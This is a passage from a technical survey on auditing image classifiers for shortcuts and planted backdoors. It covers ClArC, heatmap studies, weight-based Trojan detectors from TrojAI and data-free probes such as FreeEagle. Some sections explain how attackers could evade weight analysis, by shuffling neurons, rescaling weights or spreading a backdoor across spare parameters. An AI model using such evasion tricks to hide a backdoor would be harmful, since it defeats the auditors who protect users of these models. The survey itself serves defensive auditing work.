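Once a person has identified a cue, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) reduces its influence on the model. Both versions of ClArC need a description of the cue, which for a watermark can be a cut-out of its pixels. For a more varied cue, such as plasters, the auditor collects pictures with and without it, records the model's activations on them at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$ in activation space, called a concept activation vector.

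Augmentative ClArC adds the cue to training examples from every class and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts any particular class. Projective ClArC leaves the weights alone and inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\top})\,a+vv^{\top}z$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. The step replaces the part of $a$ that lies along $v$ with the average for pictures without the cue and leaves the rest of $a$ unchanged. If pictures without plasters average 1 along $v$ and a picture with a plaster measures 7, the step changes the 7 to 1. This works well only if $v$ describes the cue and nothing else.

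Anders and colleagues pasted each cue onto every ImageNet validation picture to test how much models depended on it. The cue for "jigsaw puzzle", a pattern of cut lines, made accuracy collapse in a model with ordinary extra training, while a model with augmentative ClArC stayed about 50% accurate. The watermark from "garbage truck" hardly affected either model. So a model may not depend much on a cue even when the cue forms its own cluster and is bright on the heatmaps. An auditor who finds a candidate cue should add it to other pictures, or remove it, and check whether the model's predictions change.

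In ISIC 2019, the plasters point to a benign class, so a plaster beside a melanoma could lead to a missed cancer, whereas the surgical ink in the melanoma study caused false alarms. When the researchers added the plaster direction to the activations at layer 4 for every picture, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.30. Projective ClArC brought it back to 0.96, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection removes the same direction that the test had added. Heatmaps of pictures with real plasters are better evidence. When the researchers applied the projection at layer 10, relevance moved from the plasters to the moles, but they show this for only three pictures.

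The results on Adience were mixed. The model initially predicted gender with 94.0% accuracy. The researchers computed the collar direction only from pictures of men because so few of the women wore collars. On pictures of women, the projection sometimes removed a pearl necklace or long hair instead. At layer 10, the projection corrected the predictions for 3.1% of the women the model had misclassified but introduced errors for 0.9% of those it had classified correctly. For men, the figures were 8.4% and 0.4%. Overall accuracy fell because the model had started with far more correct predictions than wrong ones. Some loss is expected even when the method works, because collars help predict gender in test pictures from the same collection. An auditor therefore can't use accuracy on that collection to determine whether the projection removed a shortcut or damaged the model.

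### Why the search needs both images and people

SpRAy needs images because a heatmap explains one prediction on one input. If no image contains a ruler, no heatmap can highlight one, even if the model depends heavily on rulers. SpRAy also clusters the heatmaps, so it needs enough images with the cue to form a group. Some methods avoid the need for existing images by generating them from the model, but a person still has to interpret the results.

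People are also needed to decide which features are relevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task, but the definition takes the set of relevant features as given. The strength of a correlation does not show whether the feature is relevant, because even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

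A waterbird classifier's reliance on the background is a shortcut if the client wants to recognise birds, but not if the client wants to recognise habitats. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, both clients' labels divide the pictures in the same way. Any statistic the auditor computes from the model, pictures and labels will then be the same for both clients, so it can't show whether relying on the water is a shortcut.

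A photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is easy to judge, because it is an accident of how someone collected the pictures and is irrelevant to either client. Cues that reflect real regularities, such as waterbirds living near water, are harder to judge. In medicine, the judgement can require a specialist, because someone without training in dermatology could not say whether redness around a mole is evidence of disease or a distraction. A client could list the legitimate features in advance and let software apply the list, but writing it would still require human judgement.

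### Cues that nobody suspects

In many demonstrations of heatmaps, the researchers already knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the auditor doesn't know the cue. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. They then trained more models on altered data in which one class always had a planted cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

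To confirm that a model had learned a cue, they added it to pictures that the model did not already place in the cue's class $j$, and measured how often this changed the answer to $j$:

$$\mathrm{score}=P\big[f(x+\text{cue})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big]$$

This is the attack success rate, excluding pictures already in the target class. Models above 0.85 counted as dependent on the cue, and models below 0.1 for all three cues counted as normal.

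The researchers compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely gradient heatmaps of pictures with the cue matched an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue.

| Model | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
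| Normal, shown the same tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Depends on the blur | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The heatmaps marked the tag in models that depended on it, but they also marked it in normal models. For dogs, the normal models' heatmaps matched the ideal slightly better than those of the dependent models. An auditor who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. The heatmaps mostly failed to reveal the blur, even on blurred pictures. Three other heatmap methods had similar problems. Guided backpropagation, which marked the tag most clearly, was also among the most prone to false alarms.

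An auditor who does not suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of dependent and normal models on such pictures and concluded that an auditor would not notice the problem from the heatmaps. Their evidence is less clear, since the similarity for gradient heatmaps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on their own scale. But two normal models trained separately would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and an auditor with one suspect model has no normal version to compare it with. Even if the auditor noticed a difference, nothing in a picture without a tag would show that a tag caused it.

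Two other kinds of explanation have the same limitation:

- **Concept testing** uses a concept activation vector to measure how much a class's score changes when the activations move in the direction of a chosen concept. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between dependent and normal models.
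- **Training-point ranking** lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. If a model depends on the tag and the auditor gives it a picture with a tag, many of the top-ranked pictures have tags too. The auditor has to choose such a picture and notice what the results have in common. A common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked pictures from the correct class, went up in the dependent models, so it could make a defective model look better.

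The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each person saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The researchers told half the groups about possible spurious cues. Among people who had not been told, the median rating for a model that depended on a cue was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations may have raised doubts, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Among people who had been told, only those using concept testing rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, so professional auditors might do better.

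*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare every type of explanation on cues the user doesn't know about, and concludes in its subtitle that some may be effective. Both positions can be right if an explanation contains enough information to distinguish the models but people don't notice it.

SpRAy avoids part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues describe. It processes every picture in a class, so the auditor doesn't have to find the ones with the cue, and nobody needed to suspect male chests before the cluster appeared. But it still relies on heatmaps, so if they don't reveal a blurred background, clustering them is unlikely to help.

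### How far automation goes

Having software propose the concepts can reduce the reliance on human suspicion. An early method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step on their planted cues, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the pictures they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

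Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the model's own mistakes to find suspicious concepts. They tested the method on Waterbirds, a collection that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. A model that relies on the background will miss waterbirds on land and mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds. To correct a missed waterbird, one could make the picture look more like water. To correct a landbird on water, one could take the water away. The method looks for concepts that behave like the water in both cases:

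1. Collect the pictures that the model assigns to one class, and cut them into patches.
2. Record the activations $A$ for the patches at the last hidden layer, and factor them as $A\approx UW^{\top}$ with no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each patch.
3. For each picture that the model wrongly left out of the class or wrongly put into it, move the activations a step towards the correct answer: $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$, where $L$ is the loss and $d$ the step size. The weights stay the same.
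4. Check which concepts are present before and after the step.
5. Score each concept by how consistently the step adds it to missed pictures and removes it from wrongly included ones.

For concept $k$ in class $y$, the score is

$$S_{y,k}=\tfrac12\left(E^{y,k}_{\mathrm{FN}}+E^{y,k}_{\mathrm{FP}}\right)$$

Suppose a model misses 40 waterbirds, and the step adds the concept "sea" to 30 of these pictures and removes it from 2. Then $E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is 28/40, or 0.70. If the model also mistakes 25 landbirds for waterbirds, and the step removes "sea" from 16 of them and adds it to 1, $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is 15/25, or 0.60. The score is 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55, so the method flags the concept.

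This reasoning assumes that the model still detects the bird's features in a waterbird image that it misclassifies. If reeds hide most of the bird, the correction might add bird features instead, and a legitimate concept would get a higher score.

To test whether the flagged concepts matter, Vitry and colleagues removed them from the activations while the model was running. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. In the second collection, the celebrity portraits of CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue. In the third, a set of coloured digits, the results depended on which pictures the researchers used for the audit.

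| Worst-group accuracy | Before | Flagged concepts removed | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 15.0–30.4% | 4.6–19.1% |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is good evidence that the method found something the model wrongly relied on. The 10.4-point gain on CelebA is less certain, because the random-removal result has a standard error of 17.9 points. On the digits, removing the flagged concepts made the worst group worse, possibly because colour and digit shape shared the same concepts. Methods that use labels for the cue and retrain at least part of the model reach 81% to 93% on Waterbirds and CelebA, though the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

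The method can also flag concepts in a model that has no shortcut. In digit models trained without a colour cue, it flagged one or two concepts per model on average, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on which pictures were used for the audit. None of these concepts scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided the false alarms, but it would also miss more real shortcuts. The researchers checked their threshold on Waterbirds using masks that show which pixels are background. An auditor looking for an unknown cue would not have these masks, or the labels needed to measure worst-group accuracy.

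Vitry and colleagues call their method label-free because it needs no labels for the cue. It does need the correct class label for each audit picture, access to the model's activations and gradients, and enough mistakes to analyse. If the audit pictures have the same correlation as the training data, a model that relies on the shortcut will make few informative mistakes. The auditor may then have to collect unusual pictures, such as waterbirds on land, and choosing them requires some idea of the cue.

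Software can also suggest names for the concepts. Vitry and colleagues give the patches that most strongly activate each concept to NOVIC, a classifier that can output almost any noun. NOVIC builds on CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match pictures with text. For the landbird backgrounds, NOVIC suggested "bamboo", and for the waterbird backgrounds "wave", "sea" and "blue whale". The patches showed no whales, but a person can easily see that the concept is open water. Vitry and colleagues note that other methods that propose biases with vision-language models often need a person to check the proposals too.

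| Method | Images | Labels | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Many per class, including some with the cue | Class of each picture | Whether each cluster shows a legitimate cue |
| Concept testing | Examples with and without the concept | Which pictures show the concept | Which concepts to test, and whether the model may use them |
| Projective ClArC | Examples with and without the cue | Which pictures show the cue | Which cue to suppress, and whether $v$ captures it |
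| Gradient probe | Audit pictures that include mistakes | Class of each picture | Where to set the threshold, and whether each flagged concept is legitimate |
| Naming with NOVIC | Patches that activate a concept | None | Whether the name fits, and whether the cue is legitimate |

On CelebA, the names help little with the last of these decisions. For one concept that the gradient probe flagged in the "blond" class, the top suggestions were "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". A model should use hair to recognise blond hair, so an auditor who read only the names would probably clear the concept. After looking at the patches, the researchers suspected that the concept reflected the length and shape of the hair, which are related to gender, rather than its colour. Another flagged concept, in the "not blond" class, consisted entirely of dark hair, and they could not tell which aspect of it was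 the problem.

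## Classifying a model by its weights

An auditor who has no images from the task can still read the model's weights, but can't compute a heatmap or search for a patch that works on real pictures. A backdoored model has to detect its trigger and a clean model doesn't, so planting a backdoor must change some of the weights. Weight analysis looks for those changes without running the model.

Nobody knows in advance how a backdoor will change a model's weights, so most methods learn the changes from reference models. The auditor describes each reference model with a list of numbers and trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The classifier then scores the suspect model.

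### Summarising each layer

A TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute described each model with statistics of its layers. Reese and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Compute the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation and similar statistics of a layer's weights. In a convolutional layer, also do this for each channel, because a change in one channel can disappear in the layer's average.
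2. Arrange the layer's weights in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs in different directions.
3. Repeat this for every layer and join the results into one list.
4. Train a classifier on the lists from the reference models. The team used methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forests.
5. Compute the same list for the suspect model and read off the classifier's score.

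One of the statistics is the stable rank,

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 1.5. If a backdoor strengthened one direction and raised the 4 to an 8, the stable rank would fall to 1.125. Ordinary training also produces strong directions, so a low value proves little by itself.

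*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round had larger weights than clean ones, as they might if a small trigger is to have a large effect. It measured the weights by their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that classifying by them was no better than guessing. But a random forest given each layer's norm separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about the backdoor, though the researchers have no good explanation of why.

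### Using the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues' own detector skips the statistics and uses individual weights. It is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a model has a backdoor as

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u^{\top}\theta+b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of the model's weights, $u$ holds one coefficient for each weight, and $b$ is a constant. This classifier can detect that a certain weight tends to be higher in backdoored models, but not that it is higher only when another weight is lower. All the models must have the same architecture, so that each position in the list refers to the same place in the network.

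An image classifier can have tens of millions of weights, while the auditor has at most a few hundred reference models. With more weights than models, a linear classifier can almost always separate the reference models perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels at random. The researchers therefore shorten the list first:

1. Train a separate classifier on each tensor (one array of parameters, such as a layer's weights), test it on held-out reference models, and keep the 25 tensors that work best.
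2. Rescale each tensor to a standard deviation of 1. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract that model's weights.
3. Use each remaining weight as a detector on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Fit the logistic regression to those weights.

Subtracting the pretrained model's weights leaves only what changed during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts the model to a new task. In the object detection round of August 2022, AUC was 0.96 with the subtraction and 0.90 without it.

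The best of many weights can appear to detect backdoors by chance. Suppose 25 million weights vary independently and have nothing to do with backdoors. On 144 reference models, half of them backdoored, the best of those weights would still have an AUC of about 0.75. A detector's accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on models that were not used to choose the weights.

### Why the order of the neurons matters

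Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. For example, suppose a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons has the output $5\phi(2x)+4\phi(-x)$. Its incoming weights are $(2,-1)$ and its outgoing weights are $(5,4)$. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights $(-1,2)$ and outgoing weights $(4,5)$, and the output is the same sum with its terms in the other order.

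The same is true of a whole layer. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the neurons. Then

$$W_2P^{\top}\phi(PW_1x+Pb_1)=W_2P^{\top}P\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)$$

The first step works because $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately, and the second because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. A layer with 128 neurons has $128!$ possible orders, or about $4\times10^{215}$.

Training from random starting weights is as likely to put a layer's neurons in one order as another. The neuron that responds to the trigger can be third in one reference model and ninety-seventh in the next, so no fixed position separates clean models from backdoored ones. Layer statistics such as the mean, the norm and the singular values avoid this problem because they don't change when the neurons are reordered.

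Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$ become $(-1,2)$, and each position in the list refers to a rank, such as the tenth-smallest weight. Sorting also discards information about which weights belong together. The network $4\phi(2x)+5\phi(-x)$ computes a different function from the example above, but its sorted weights are the same.

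The researchers compared the two versions on two sets of models. The models from the Trojan Detection Challenge started from random weights, and those from TrojAI's September 2022 round started from shared pretrained models.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
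| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German road signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For the vision transformers trained on German road signs, the detector was useless without sorting but good with it. The researchers averaged over repeated tests on 25 held-out models, so the 0.44 probably means the detector performed at chance, not below it. They don't explain the perfect unsorted score on CIFAR-100, although those models also started from random weights.

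Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so each neuron stays roughly where it was in the pretrained model. Sorting then discards positions that were already comparable across models. How much this hurts detection is unclear, because the sorted and unsorted detectors both scored 0.99 on the September 2022 leaderboard.

An attacker can also shuffle a finished model's neurons without changing its behavior, which could make a classifier that uses unsorted weights useless even on fine-tuned models. A TrojAI team from SRI International used histograms of the weights and singular values to build detectors whose outputs don't depend on the order of neurons or layers. The detectors' AUC was 0.88 in the August 2022 round and 0.68 in the September 2022 round, well below the linear classifier's.

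Sorting doesn't fully prevent this kind of evasion either. If $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, an attacker can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. The network's output stays the same, but the sorted lists change.

### Compared with trigger inversion

Three TrojAI rounds on images allow a comparison between weight analysis and trigger inversion. The figures are AUCs.

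| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (linear) | 0.96 |
| Road-sign classification, September 2022 | 0.99 (linear) | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 (linear), 0.75 (layer statistics) | 0.93 |

The comparison is fair only if both methods were tested on the same models. TrojAI divided each round into training, test and holdout sets, and the linear classifier's figures come from the public leaderboard, which used the test set. Reese and colleagues don't state which set produced the trigger inversion figures or the 0.75. But in both object detection rounds, the inversion results match the best competing results that Huster and colleagues copied from the leaderboard, in both AUC and cross-entropy. Those inversion results therefore almost certainly come from the same test models.

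There is no such match for September 2022. The best competing method on that leaderboard scored 0.96, so the linear classifier led by only 0.03, much less than the table suggests. With 216 models in the test set, an AUC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.03, so if the 0.86 comes from a different set of models, chance could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The choice of set matters more for the 0.75, because the training and test models in the February 2023 round had different distributions and triggers. If the team measured the 0.75 on held-out training models, its detector was never tested on the change that made the linear classifier fail, and it might have done much worse on the test set. If the team measured it on the test set, layer statistics were more robust to the change than individual weights were. Trigger inversion performed better than both methods in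 either case.

The mismatch between training and test models is a more likely cause of the linear classifier's low scores in February 2023 than the small number of reference models, about 40 per architecture. All seven versions that the researchers tried in that round scored between 0.51 and 0.56, but the classifier reached 0.97 in a text round with equally few reference models. Reese and colleagues point out that the August 2022 round used two architectures and one dataset, which favoured detectors trained on reference models, while the February 2023 round used a variety of both.

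ODSCAN won the February 2023 round. Because it searches each suspect model for a trigger, it depends less on whether that model resembles earlier ones. It was also reasonably fast, taking a few hundred seconds per model in the August 2022 round. Weight analysis usually takes much less computation than trigger inversion, but computing the layer statistics for the February 2023 round took 34 hours, or about 11 minutes per model if the team computed them for the 185 test models.

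### Why larger models are harder

A larger model has more parameters that its task doesn't need. An attacker can spread a backdoor over many of them, so that each weight changes too little to stand out but the changes add up to a strong response to the trigger. A small model working near the limit of its capacity has fewer spare parameters, so a backdoor has to make larger changes to fewer weights. How well a model can hide a backdoor depends on its size relative to the difficulty of its task, so even a medium-sized network could hide one well if its task is easy.

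Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. They warn that size may not be the only cause. A larger model gives the detector more features to choose from, which makes chance matches more common unless the auditor adds reference models. Different architectures may also hide backdoors differently.

The pretrained TrojAI models in the sorting experiment don't follow the pattern. Without sorting, the linear classifier did at least as well on the ResNet and vision transformer models as on MobileNet, a much smaller network. All of these models started from known pretrained weights, and subtracting those weights may remove much of the variation that would otherwise hide the backdoor.

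### Reference models in place of images

Huster and colleagues found that their detector generally needs about 50 reference models with the suspect's architecture. To train them, an auditor with one purchased classifier needs images from the task and must guess how the supplier trained the classifier and what attackers do.

The sorted detector can detect a trigger that is missing from its reference models, at least when little else differs. The researchers trained 400 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes, and gave the backdoored ones either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. When they trained the detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other, its AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. But the pictures and architecture stayed the same, which an auditor can't count on. The AUC of 0.52 in February 2023 shows that the method can do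 barely better than chance when more than the trigger changes.

Compression could cause a similar mismatch. Suppliers often prune a network (remove some of its weights) or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits) to make it run faster. Reese and colleagues warn that such changes can look like a backdoor or hide one. An auditor could compress the reference models in the same way, but would first need to find out what the supplier did.

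Weight analysis also produces only a score, whereas trigger inversion gives the auditor a patch that a supplier can check. A TrojAI team led by Perspecta and Indiana University suggests screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then examining the suspicious ones with trigger inversion. This would save time, but any backdoored model that passed the screening would never reach the second check.

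Some trigger inversion methods need reference models too. TopoTrigger, from the SRI team, recovers several candidate triggers for each model, then uses a classifier trained on reference models to decide whether the triggers' shapes, colours and effects indicate a backdoor. In the team's tests, training on ten times as many models raised accuracy by about 10%.

### Looking for an unusual class

An auditor without reference models can compare the classes within the suspect model, as Neural Cleanse does with its patches. A team from the University of California San Diego compares each class's weights in the final layer. The logit for class $t$ is $w_t\cdot a+b_t$, where $a$ holds the last hidden activations, which can't be negative in most common networks. A trigger that works on every picture must produce a high logit for $t$ whatever else is in the picture, and the team found that training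 achieves this partly by making the weights in $w_t$ more positive. The weights for $t$ then have a higher sum than those for the other classes.

The team checks the sums with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose a ten-class model has nine sums between −2 and 1, including both of those values, and one sum of 6. The result is

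$$Q=\frac{6-1}{6-(-2)}=0.625$$

which is above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values. The method needs no images and hardly any computation. But the sums vary naturally by different amounts in different architectures, so the threshold is more reliable if the auditor can calibrate it on reference models. The reasoning also covers only triggers that work on every class.

A newer method applies a similar idea to the early layers of vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others and is the input to the head. Each layer adds its result to the tokens instead of replacing them, so the early layers' results are in the same space as the head's input.

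Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, first studied this space with full knowledge of the trigger. They recorded a layer's activations for pictures with and without it, and took the average difference:

$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i+\Delta)-a(x_i)\big)$$

To test whether this direction carries the backdoor, they scaled it to a unit vector $r$ and removed it from the weights of every layer that writes to the tokens, using $W_{\text{new}}=W-rr^{\top}W$. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so a single direction accounts for most of the backdoor in most of these models. The main exception was a blended trigger on CIFAR-100.

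An auditor doesn't know the trigger and can't compute $r$. The researchers' weight-only check relies on a guess about it: in a backdoored model, some early layers may write almost directly towards the target class. The check has four steps:

1. Take each class's row $c_i$ from the head, which is the direction that raises that class's logit.
2. Compute $|c_i^{\top}W|$ for the output weights $W$ of the first few layers. Large entries mean that a layer can write strongly in the direction of class $i$.
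3. Add up the entries above a threshold $t$ to get a score $s_i$.
4. Compare the highest score with the second highest:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\mathrm{std}(\text{all scores except the top}),\,t\big)}$$

A value above 3 marks the top class as a suspected target. The check takes about a minute per model and uses no images or reference models.

The check worked well on WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, and on BPP, which reduces the number of colours. Results were often borderline for SSBA, which adds a faint pattern tailored to each picture, and the check did not work at all on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. The layer-by-layer experiments suggest that these differences depend on how early information about the trigger reaches the class token. Warping and colour changes leave traces throughout the picture that the model can recognise in each token separately,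 and this information arrives early. Information about fixed patterns such as patches arrives in later layers, which the check doesn't examine.

Searches like Neural Cleanse handle small patch triggers best, so they and the weight check could complement each other. But like DistScan, the weight check depends on settings that an auditor has no easy way to choose, here the threshold and the number of layers. WaNet stood out at many of the settings the researchers tried, and SSBA at fewer. The paper's main text gives no false positive rate for clean models. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could avoid the check fairly easily.

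### Detecting bias from weights

Auditors can also analyze weights to look for shortcuts and group disparities. Serna, DeAlcala and colleagues (2021), in *IFBiD*, describe their method as the first to detect bias in a convolutional network from its weights alone. They trained 84,000 deliberately biased models, then trained a bias detector on the weights of most of them.

Of these, 48,000 recognised handwritten digits and had learned to use colour as a shortcut. The researchers gave each digit its own typical colour in the training pictures, with one of four amounts of random variation. Less variation made the colour a better clue to the digit. Every model scored above 99% on its own training pictures. On digits with random colours, models with the weakest shortcut were 75% to 94% accurate, depending on the digit, while those with the strongest were 32% to 59% accurate.

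The other 36,000 models classified faces as male or female. The researchers trained each one on faces from only one of three groups, which the dataset labels Asian, Black and Caucasian. Accuracy was about 89% on the group a model had trained on and 6 to 9 percentage points lower on the other two.

The detector is a neural network with a separate module for each layer of the inspected model. In the best version, a module passes the layer's filters through a small convolution, keeps the largest value from each filter, applies another convolution, and keeps the largest values across all the filters, which makes the order of the filters irrelevant. A final fully connected layer combines the modules' outputs and predicts the type or level of bias. Serna and colleagues tested it on models trained with different pictures from the same collections.

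For the digits, the detector distinguished the strongest shortcut from the weakest with more than 99% accuracy, and the best designs reached about 90% with only 100 training models. The detector identified which of the four levels a model had with about 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For the faces, the revised version of the paper reports 83% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The detector identified 95% of the models trained on Asian faces and 79% of those trained on each of the other two groups. InsideBias, an earlier method from the same group that runs 60 face pictures through the model, identified 86% of the models trained on Black faces but only 23% and 3% of those trained on the other two groups.

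These results show that both kinds of bias leave patterns in the weights of small networks, but not that the detector can confirm that a model is unbiased. Every face model in the study favoured one of the three groups, so the detector learned to identify which group a model favours, not whether it favours one at all. Even the digit models with the weakest shortcut relied on colour to some extent.

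The networks had only about 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, and the detector works only on models with exactly the same architecture as its training models. Training a collection of this size would take far more compute with larger networks. No later study seems to extend the method to large vision models or to shortcuts in ordinary photographs. To check a skin classifier for reliance on rulers this way, an auditor would have to train many classifiers that rely on rulers and many that don't. The auditor would need skin images for this and would already have to suspect the ruler.

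## Probing a model with noise

Besides reading the weights, an auditor without images can use data-free probing, which means running all or part of the model on random noise or on noise adjusted by an optimiser. The auditor looks for a class that the model favours even though nothing in the input resembles it. The changes that make a backdoor trigger work can also affect the model's response to noise.

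### Optimising the noise

DF-TND, a detector from *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), starts with random images and uses gradients to change them until they strongly excite the network's neurons. It then checks whether the changed images also raise one class's score by an unusually large amount. The neurons that respond to a trigger tend to be easy to excite, so the search may recreate part of the trigger.

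Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, start in the middle of the network instead. They reason that the early layers of a backdoored model extract the features of the trigger along with those of the task, and that the later layers then give the trigger priority. To do this, the later layers have to suppress the features of the classes that the backdoor works on and promote the target class. Even a perfect example of one of those classes should then give the target a slightly raised probability, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001. The auditor looks for this rise as follows:

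1. Cut the network at a layer near the middle, such as the 8th layer of VGG-16, and keep the later part, $g$.
2. For each class $c$, start from random activations $h$ and use gradients to minimise $\ell(c, g(h))+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_2$, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is 0.005. This produces activations that $g$ confidently assigns to $c$.
3. Repeat the search, average the two results, feed the average to $g$, and record the probabilities of all the other classes.
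4. For each class $k$, compute $v_k$, its average probability on the activations made for the other classes.
5. Compare the highest average with the rest, using their first and third quartiles:

$$M=\frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

If the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003 and the highest average is 0.011, $M$ is 4. A clean model can also have a high average because some classes resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, for example, the activations for "dog" also raise the probability of "cat". If a weak backdoor raises the average of a second class to about the same level, the third quartile rises and $M$ can drop below its value for a clean model. In one example, a clean model scored 0.96 and two backdoored models scored 3.68 and 0.40. FreeEagle therefore flags any model whose score is far above or below that of a typical clean model.

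Fu and colleagues compared the two detectors on models with patch triggers, some of which worked on every class and some only on certain source classes. The table gives the share of backdoored models each detector caught, with false positive rates of at most 5%.

| Network | DF-TND, every class | DF-TND, some classes | FreeEagle, every class | FreeEagle, some classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 18% | 99% | 74% |
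| GoogLeNet | 23% | 19% | 99% | 89% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 71% |
| Seven-layer network | 5% | 4% | 97% | 78% |

Fu and colleagues explain that DF-TND relies on finding one change that pushes any input into the target class. Like Neural Cleanse, it therefore does poorly on triggers that work only on inputs from some classes. FreeEagle makes separate activations for each class, so it examines every pair of source and target classes.

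This explanation accounts for the ResNet-50 results, but in the other three networks DF-TND also missed most of the backdoors that work on every class. Fu and colleagues suspect that DF-TND needs a deep network, because it has to reconstruct a picture from the model and deeper networks give better reconstructions.

The results in the table use a separate threshold for each type of trigger. With a single threshold for all the models in the study, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored ones and DF-TND caught 11%. FreeEagle also does better when there are more classes to compare. For blended triggers that work on every class, it caught 99% of the models with 43 classes and 73% of those with ten, although the two groups also used different architectures.

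### Random numbers in the head

FreeEagle runs a gradient search for every class, which took about 18 minutes per model for 43 road sign classes. HTell, the detector from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, avoids this search by sending random numbers straight to the model's head.

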